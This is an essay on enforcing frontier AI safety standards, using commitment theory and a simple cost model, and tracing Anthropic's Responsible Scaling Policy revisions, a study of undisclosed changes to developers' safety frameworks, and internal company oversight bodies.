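# Who should enforce AI safety standards, and what independent enforcement requires

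## What it takes for a safety standard to bind a developer

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers also write most of the safety standards they work under. A safety standard is any rule, whoever wrote it, that a developer should meet before or while it trains, uses or releases a model. The best-known kind is the safety framework, a published document that describes which model capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy. All three address catastrophic risk, defined with some variation as the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. The developers write these commitments, judge their own compliance and can revise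 the text unilaterally, a combination that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) ranks among the weakest designs in AI governance. Before considering who would be a better enforcer, we need to ask whether a rule held on those terms restrains a company at all.

The first frameworks appeared in 2023. They follow an if-then pattern. If a model can give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, for example, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It lists conditions for halting development and deployment among the shared features, and notes that developers may update the policies as they learn more. The if-then pattern doesn't specify who enforces it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*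 (2024) presented it as a tool for various actors with different means of enforcement, though most discussion at the time concerned companies' voluntary promises.

In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a common set of such promises. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, commits each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk below the threshold. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" so long as they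 publish the change and their reasons. Twelve developers later published frameworks. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who wrote a scientific report for the summit, welcomed the pledge but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported.

### Five functions, and who holds them

Enforcing a standard takes five powers: writing the standard, revising it, checking compliance, stopping the activity, and punishing a breach. In construction, these powers are split among several institutions, and the builder holds none of them. A professional body drafts the building code, and the city council adopts it and votes on amendments. A municipal inspector checks the beams against the code. If the beams are too thin, the building department orders work to stop, and if the builder carries on anyway, a court imposes a fine.

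Suppose the city now lets the builder choose and pay the inspector. The code, the stop order and the court stay the same, but the builder has gained some influence over checking. Or suppose the inspector stays independent, but the city lets the builder amend the code. A builder who wants thinner beams can then change the code to allow them, and even an honest inspector will have to pass them.

At Seoul the companies kept four of the five functions. They set the thresholds (with input from governments "as appropriate"), can revise their approach, assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and decide whether to hold back a model. The text doesn't assign the fifth, punishing violations, to anyone. The companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in the assessment.

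The usual remedy is independent enforcement, in which a party that the developer cannot overrule, dismiss or defund checks compliance, stops violations and punishes them. This may fall short if the developer can amend the standard, like a builder who can amend the building code, because an independent enforcer can only enforce the version in force at the time.

### The argument from revisability

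The case against standards that their subject can rewrite does not depend on bad faith. It goes as follows.

1. A constraint makes a difference only when the developer wants to act against it. A ban on releasing untested models costs a company nothing in a month when the tests are already complete.
2. A developer that can revise or waive a rule cheaply will do so whenever acting against the rule is worth more to it than the revision costs.
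3. If revision costs next to nothing, the developer will therefore revise or waive the rule at more or less every moment when it wants to act against it.
4. So a rule that its subject can cheaply revise does not constrain that subject.

A framework can also help people who fully intend to comply, by specifying which tests engineers should run and when they should stop, so the opening premise is too strong if read literally. This guidance is useful, but a company would get the same benefit from an internal handbook. The conclusion is only about whether a framework constrains a developer.

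The idea has a long history outside AI. In his lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) observed that the law enforces promises to other people but not promises to oneself: "One may not contract with himself." Whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, so a smoker who promises himself never to smoke again can let himself off whenever he wants a cigarette. Schelling called such a promise a "vow". He also listed what people do when vows fail them, and most of it involves objects or other people. They keep no liquor in the house, take a job where nobody may smoke, or ask a friend to pull the string tied to a loose tooth.

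If a developer can change its published safety framework without anyone's consent, it both makes the promise and decides whether to release itself from it. For the purposes of Schelling's argument, the framework is then only a vow, even though the developer addresses it to the public, because the public has no say in that decision.

Adding a third party helps only if that party refuses to release the developer from its commitment. Schelling's earlier *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with an outsider that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. Since paying a higher price would bring him less than $4,000 of benefit, the seller has to believe him. But the seller can find the outsider and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the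 buyer's commitment is only as firm as the outsider's refusal to renegotiate. Schelling imagined institutions whose business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. A safety inspector who depends on the developer's goodwill would be open to renegotiating.

Schelling's smoker changes his mind between morning and evening, but *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the same problem arises even for a policymaker whose goals never change. Suppose a government wants no houses on a flood plain. If houses are built there anyway, its best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the levees. It has made the best choice available at each point and still ended up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. In the paper's two-period model, the government chooses its second-period policy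 after the first-period decisions have been made, so it ignores how the expectation of that policy shaped those decisions. Discretion is enough to cause this, even when officials are not "stupid or evil".

A similar problem arises with AI. A legislature may put off regulation, or a rival may spend longer on testing, because it expects a developer's framework to hold. Once they have done so, the developer has the benefit of its promise, and relaxing the framework may well be its best option. If the legislature and the rival expect this, the promise is not credible in the sense used in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), because they do not believe the developer will follow through. Kydland and Prescott proposed making economic rules slow and difficult to change outside emergencies, for instance by having Congress pass rules that take effect two years later.

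### What breaking a rule costs, and what revising it costs

A small model makes it possible to see when the argument works. Let G be what the developer expects to gain by acting against the rule, on its own reckoning and after allowing for any harm to others that it cares about. There are two ways to get G. The developer can break the rule, which costs qS + R: the chance q of punishment, times the sanction S, plus the reputation R that it loses as a rule-breaker. Or it can revise or waive the rule and then act within the new text, at a cost of C. It will pick the cheaper way, so the rule holds only while

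min(qS + R, C) > G.

Suppose a developer's framework forbids release until a set of safety tests is complete. Finishing them would take two months and let a rival reach the market first, and the developer values avoiding that at $100 million. Breaking the framework carries a 50% chance of a $1 billion fine and would also cost $50 million in reputation. The expected cost is therefore 0.5 × $1 billion + $50 million, or $550 million, far more than the developer would gain. But rewriting the clause costs only $10 million, in staff time and minor embarrassment, so the developer can rewrite it, release the model and come out $90 million ahead without breaking any rule.

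| Invented case ($ million) | Cost of breaking, qS + R | Cost of revising, C | Gain, G | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fine, cheap revision | 550 | 10 | 100 | Developer revises the rule |
| Fine doubled | 1,050 | 10 | 100 | Developer revises the rule |
| Costly revision | 550 | 150 | 100 | Rule holds |
| Costly revision, bigger gain | 550 | 150 | 400 | Developer revises the rule |

A developer that would lose more by breaking a rule than by revising it will revise it. Raising the fine further then has no effect unless revision also becomes harder. This is a problem for laws that penalize developers for violating a framework they maintain themselves.

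A delay of the kind Kydland and Prescott proposed can deter a developer from revising its framework, even without a fine. If a change took effect only after six months, a developer chasing a two-month lead would gain nothing from making it.

### How far reputation can bind

The cost of revision, C, can be large in the model, which gives some support to people who would leave standards with developers. A company may have used its framework to recruit staff, reassure customers and argue against stricter laws, so weakening the text could be expensive. Schelling called the pledge of one's reputation a potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only one available. In the third row of the table, the cost of revision is $150 million and the rule holds. At that cost, the rule stops every departure worth less than $150 million but no larger ones, so a self-imposed standard binds partly.

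The models most likely to cross a danger threshold are the most capable ones, which are usually also the most valuable to release. So G will tend to be largest when the rule matters most.

Schelling added that pledging a reputation works only if other people can see both the original position and the final outcome. We can include this condition in the model by splitting C into a fixed cost A of making the change and a loss of trust L, which the developer suffers only if readers notice. If they notice with probability n, then C = A + nL. Suppose A is $10 million and L is $400 million. If the chance of notice is 10%, revision costs $50 million, and a gain of $100 million defeats the rule. If the chance is 50%, revision costs $210 million, and the rule holds against the same gain.

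*Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) examines whether developers disclose changes to their safety frameworks. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that he could retrieve and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For 64% of material changes, someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would not learn that the particular commitment had changed in that direction. The figure falls to 30% on a lenient count, which accepts accounts that mention the commitment or its general class without giving the direction or substance of the change. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and the accounts missed 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

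These figures do not measure n directly. The frameworks are public, anyone can compare two versions, and a nonprofit called the Midas Project logs edits that companies did not announce. Some of the weakenings may also be sensible corrections. The coding relied heavily on an AI model; Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually, and no second person coded them independently. Still, a developer that wanted to revise its framework easily would want the kind of account that Zhu most often found. The law has begun to discourage such accounts, but only weakly. California requires a large developer to publish a materially changed framework with a justification within thirty days, but as Zhu points out, a justification may explain why the text changed without listing what changed.

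A developer can also escape a commitment without changing its text if the wording is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the same twelve developers, found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept them. A developer that adopted every best practice already in use among its peers would score 54% on the assessment's scale, three times the current median. In the model, vague wording lowers q, because a breach has to be demonstrated before anyone can punish it, and it probably lowers R as well.

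An older set of promises gives a rough idea of what reputation alone achieves. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave the companies an average score of 17% on that commitment. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, so the low score could partly reflect a lack of disclosure. But if outsiders cannot see whether a company kept a promise, the company risks little of its reputation by breaking it.

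### Options for enforcement from outside

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out three ways of securing compliance with safety standards. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, yet they judged that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough.

The mildest option Anderljung and colleagues describe is voluntary certification, in which governments encourage outside bodies to assess whether companies meet a standard. A stricter one would give a supervisory authority the power to demand information from developers, inspect sites, require audits, publish the names of offenders, impose fines and, for the worst conduct, shut a company out of the market. The strictest is a licence that a developer must obtain before it widely deploys a model, and perhaps before it develops one, since thieves can steal a model before release and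 companies use models internally long before the public sees them. They wanted licensing only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate.

These options affect different terms in the model. A supervisory authority raises q and S, but if it enforces the developer's own framework, C stays the same and the example of the doubled fine applies. A licence requires the developer to get someone else's approval before it can proceed, and if the licensing body applies its own standard, the developer gains nothing by editing its own document. Anderljung and colleagues wanted AI researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives to develop the standards together, with regular updates. C would then be the cost of persuading other people to change the rule. That cost is finite, and for a rich company it is the cost of lobbying.

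### Reasons to leave enforcement with developers

Developers know their own models better than anyone else. An authority without comparable expertise may test for the wrong things or have to rely on the developer's claims. Anderljung and colleagues accept that serious enforcement requires skilled staff.

Developers also have the advantage of speed. A company can correct a badly drawn threshold within days, while one written into statute may remain for years. Kydland and Prescott recommended that monetary rules be slow to change, but that slowness is a drawback in a field where the tests themselves keep changing. Schelling also saw no reason to assume that binding promises are generally good, since people might commit themselves to contracts they regret.

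An overseer can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Anderljung and colleagues suggest defences such as rotating officials and making them wait before they take jobs in the industry. Officials with the power to stop dangerous models can also misuse it for political ends, for example by stopping a safe model because its maker has offended the government.

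The remaining reason is competition. Safety work takes money and time, and a less careful rival can skip it. When Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back unilaterally, it argued, according to The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*, that if one responsible developer pauses while others carry on, those with weaker protections set the pace. In the model, a rival close behind raises G for everyone. This is a serious objection to a rule that binds one company, but it has much less force against a rule that binds all the serious competitors at once. No single developer can make such a rule. An industry association cannot quite make it either, since, as *Beyond Training* (2026) notes, a self-regulatory body can bind its members but not a company that never joined.

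## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a standard its author can revise

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy, which are the fullest available record of what a developer does with a safety standard it can rewrite.

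### How the policy worked from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as the one for biological weapons, Anthropic had to move it from the ASL-2 safeguards to the stricter ASL-3 set, which guarded against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights. In announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

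Anthropic was supposed to pause training if it built models faster than it could protect them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Many readers took this as a binding promise, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

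Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start. Under version 1.0, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was close. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception considerably. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, even if the competitor was not malicious and no catastrophe was near. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. From then on, the promise to pause depended on how Anthropic's competitors behaved.

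Version 2.0 also softened the commitment to pause, as Zhu's comparison of the two texts shows. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not comply with the required safety procedures. In 2024 it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could jointly approve temporary measures. Anthropic kept a firm commitment to pause in one case, when a model in training needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place. Zhu found no mention of the softer wording in Anthropic's changelog, which described a more flexible approach that maintained the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

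### Rules that changed as they came due

Several of Anthropic's smaller revisions came just as a rule was becoming hard to follow. Anthropic's version history (2026) describes some lapses that the company reported in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes the tests worse.

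Anthropic first had to meet its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, and it made the standard easier to meet that same month. Previously, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded from the threats the standard covers were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

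Another threshold concerned AI research. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" showing how it had mitigated the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the commitment to write the case.

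These changes don't prove bad faith. Anthropic disclosed each of them, a longer interval may well produce better tests, and few companies could keep out every spy. In February it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had determined that the policy did not require a full affirmative case. But the timing fits the argument that a developer who can revise a rule changes it when it wants to act against it. When the company that has to comply also decides what it has learned, outsiders have trouble telling whether it changed a rule because of what it learned or because the rule was inconvenient.

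### What version 3.0 kept and what it turned into advice

In Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a minor revision five weeks later, pairs the two as follows.

| If AI systems can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
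|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make novel weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make a similar argument covering well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
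| Sabotage the work of an organisation that relies on them | Describe capabilities, monitoring and risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automate AI research or double the pace of progress | Pursue a list of projects on security, monitoring and testing | Make a strong argument covering hostile states, malicious employees and the models' own goals |

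The stronger security in the recommendations is roughly RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Under the old policy, Anthropic had committed to reach it when its models became capable enough. Anthropic withdrew promises about protections for models that did not yet exist but, as Williams and Freund stress, did not lower any protection already in place.

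Anthropic still commits to delay development in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, which cross the threshold for automating AI research. It will delay if it has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither commitment applies if even one competitor has such a model and cannot show that the risk is contained. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

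The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, is meant to provide some of the pressure that the old rules did. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments. In February it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for breaking its own safeguards that would match or beat the outsiders paid to find weaknesses through its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. So a non-binding goal can produce real work, but Anthropic chose this goal, designed the comparison and judged the result itself.

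Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. These reports cover some models that only its own staff use, which goes further than what other developers publish. In some cases Anthropic may justify a decision partly by marginal risk, arguing that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body inside the company, must approve the report. With their approval, Anthropic can go ahead even if it publicly concludes that the industry is imposing a high level of risk on the world.

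### When an outsider has to look

Anthropic must get external review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted in its public version that a reasonable safety researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its officers, board or trust decide whether the redactions are that extensive. When Anthropic introduced the rule, none of its models required a review, though it said it was running pilots.

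The terms of the review are better than the conditions that trigger it. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on companies like it for their revenue. They see a nearly complete report and publish their findings, and Anthropic may restrict only their disclosure of its confidential information. But Anthropic sends them the report only after its executives have approved it, then asks for comments within 30 days. Reviewers have no power to hold back a model, though their findings can embarrass the company.

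Anthropic issued four more versions by July 2026, in which some changes tightened the policy and others loosened it. Version 3.2, in April, strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the trust request an external review at any time and requiring its approval of the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, has a more demanding definition of automated AI research than version 3.1. Under version 3.1, one way to reach the threshold was for AI to double the pace of progress Anthropic would otherwise expect. Under version 3.4, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. The same definition determines when external review is compulsory and when the two commitments to delay apply, so the review requirement and both commitments now cover fewer cases.

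Anthropic holds nearly all of the five functions under version 3.4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The same two executives normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside party to check whether it followed its main procedures, though not whether the outcomes were safe. Under the policy, nobody outside the company can stop a model or punish a breach.

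### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It expected that if it paused alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy notes that this situation had not yet arisen, but Anthropic changed the rule because it thought the situation likely.

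A further reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The evidence was often ambiguous enough to let the company avoid declaring it. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

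Version 3.0 reduces this incentive by attaching fewer consequences to crossing a threshold. Having an outside assessor decide whether a model had crossed it would also reduce the incentive. The assessor would face the same ambiguous evidence but would not lose revenue by declaring the threshold crossed. The incentive is therefore as much a reason to move the checking outside the company as to loosen the rule.

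Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) lists "forcing functions", rules that would make developers work urgently on protections, among the original goals. This partly succeeded. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could manage those safeguards but doubted that it could manage the ones required for more capable models, and cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". In terms of the model described earlier, the policy held while complying with it was easier than revising it, and Anthropic revised it before that changed.

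### What GovAI and the critics made of it

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but warmed to it on closer reading. They preferred Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause openly and publish more about its risks over two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but Anthropic believed it would lose its influence by doing so. It could also have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but then it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

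They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. A Risk Report that admits high risk and justifies deployment anyway will not draw the same reaction. The change worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If they were right, dropping the promise did the public little harm, but only because the promise had never constrained Anthropic much. They also proposed commitments that Anthropic could easily have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

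The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he objected that people had relied on the promises, and that breaking them would make future agreements harder among developers and between developers and governments. In a follow-up post he read the new text as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time and readers have to trust the company.

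The most public criticism came on 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some were safety researchers, while others want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. This response shows that weakening the policy damaged Anthropic's reputation, but the damage came nine months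 after the decision and had not led Anthropic to restore the promise.

### What the competition argument implies

The competition argument fits the earlier model if we split G, the gain from acting against a rule, into two parts. Let B be what a developer would gain from releasing sooner even if all its competitors also had to wait, and let K be what it would lose by letting them get ahead, so that G = B + K. Suppose B is $30 million, K is $270 million, and revising the rule costs $150 million. If the rule binds only one company, G is $300 million, which is more than the cost of revision, so the company revises the rule. If the rule binds every competitor too, K falls to roughly zero and G to about $30 million, which is less than the cost of revision, so the company keeps the rule.

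A rule that bound every competitor would therefore remove Anthropic's main excuse for weakening its own policy. Anthropic accepts much of this in the policy, writing that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

Promises that depend on competitors' conduct are a poor substitute for independent enforcement. Zhu records that OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind added a provision in September 2025 that lets it weigh its models' risk against that of competitors' models. Because three leading developers now have similar provisions, one careless release by any company could give all three grounds to loosen their safeguards.

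Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation. Its record on this is mixed. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised a draft bill the company had shared with Congress, objecting that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal executive to block a dangerous system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing choices that had cost the company money, including its support for California's AI safety law.

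In November 2026 Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined federal legislation with compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and limits on the speed of development. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the proposal would let regulators block both commercial releases and the training of new models inside a company. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

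A national law would not bind foreign competitors. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This objection is stronger for longer delays. He estimates that American models are usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, a two-month delay for every American developer would shrink that lead but not end it. A year's delay could end it, and would need an agreement that also covered China.

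On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). So a leading developer can sometimes hold back alone without an obvious penalty, which weakens the claim that competition forbids it. However, Anthropic made this decision itself and can still reverse it.

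### Tracing commitments through twelve revisions

Journalists and bloggers covered Anthropic's revisions, but most changes to safety frameworks don't get that attention. Zhu's study, from September 2026, is the first to systematically measure how fully developers disclose these changes. The corpus holds 43 versions of the frameworks, nine related documents and every account a developer gave of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Seven of the twelve developers had published at least two versions, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in full for the main results.

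The study compares individual commitments, meaning any sentence in which a developer binds itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer one that covered the same matter, to see whether the commitment had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. He also listed new commitments. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope or trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

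Zhu then checked each material change against the developer's own account of the revision and coded it as announced, partly announced (the account mentions the subject but not what changed) or silent. The strict and lenient rates follow from these counts:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 contains examples of each. The company announced that it was ending its unilateral commitment to pause. It also announced a new schedule of Risk Reports, but did not mention that it was dropping the old trigger for a full assessment, which was a fourfold increase in the effective computing power behind a model, so Zhu counted that change as partly announced. It never mentioned that it had stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In the whole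 revision, Zhu found 86 material changes: 28 announced, 31 partly announced and 27 silent. The strict rate is (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27 ÷ 86, or 31%.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
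| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

The overall rates of 64% and 30% come from these eight revisions. The other four traced revisions were by xAI and have no rate because xAI published no account of them. Even Anthropic's account of version 3.0, which ran to more than 14,000 words, left two thirds of the changes unannounced on the strict count. A redline shows more because it marks every edit in the text. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Anthropic described the two main edits in version 3.1 as clarifications that did not significantly change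 the policy. Zhu's tracing found five material changes in that version, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline showed all five, while Anthropic's written summaries left two unannounced on the strict count.

### Which way the changes went

Of the traced changes, 75% weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and some of these were hard to spot. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, but later kept only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this change. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a doubling in the speed of AI progress, and it removed the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Other weakenings were disclosed openly. Meta's changelog states that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release"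 to "Deploy with mitigations".

The 75% figure leaves out the 173 new commitments that Zhu found developers had added to their frameworks. If these are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. New commitments do not necessarily make up for lost ones, however, since a promise to publish a report is a poor replacement for a promise to stop.

The finding that weakenings are silent more often than strengthenings, at 70% against 52%, is more fragile because it holds only on the strict count. On the lenient count the rates are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers omitted weakenings entirely about as often as strengthenings, but with weakenings they were more likely to mention the general subject without saying that the commitment had become weaker. Zhu does not infer intent to conceal, since changelog writers may simply prefer to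 describe new measures rather than lost ones.

The coding is the study's main weakness. A Claude model drafted all 710 rows, and other Claude models served as the independent check, although Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies under study. Two of these models recoded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed well with Zhu on whether a change was material, but scored only about 0.6 on whether it was announced, partly announced or silent (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. When Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate and the finding that weakening predominated therefore deserve more confidence than the lenient rate. Recoding by people who did not design the study could still change all three results.

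A framework's score also becomes less informative once the developer revises the framework. In December 2025 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. By July 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI had all published new versions, so half of those grades are for old ones.

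## OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust as checks inside the company

A safety framework that executives can rewrite might still restrain them if someone else inside the company could overrule them. OpenAI has given powers of this kind to a nonprofit board with a safety committee, and Anthropic has given them to a trust that elects most of its directors. Members of these bodies have an advantage over a regulator because they can ask about unreleased models and question the staff who built them. It is less clear that they can enforce anything management opposes, since OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and he was back within five days.

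### The dismissal of Sam Altman

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit business. On paper, the nonprofit's board was unusually free to act for a company board. It could hire and dismiss the chief executive, and it chose its own members. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the business but had no vote on the board. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

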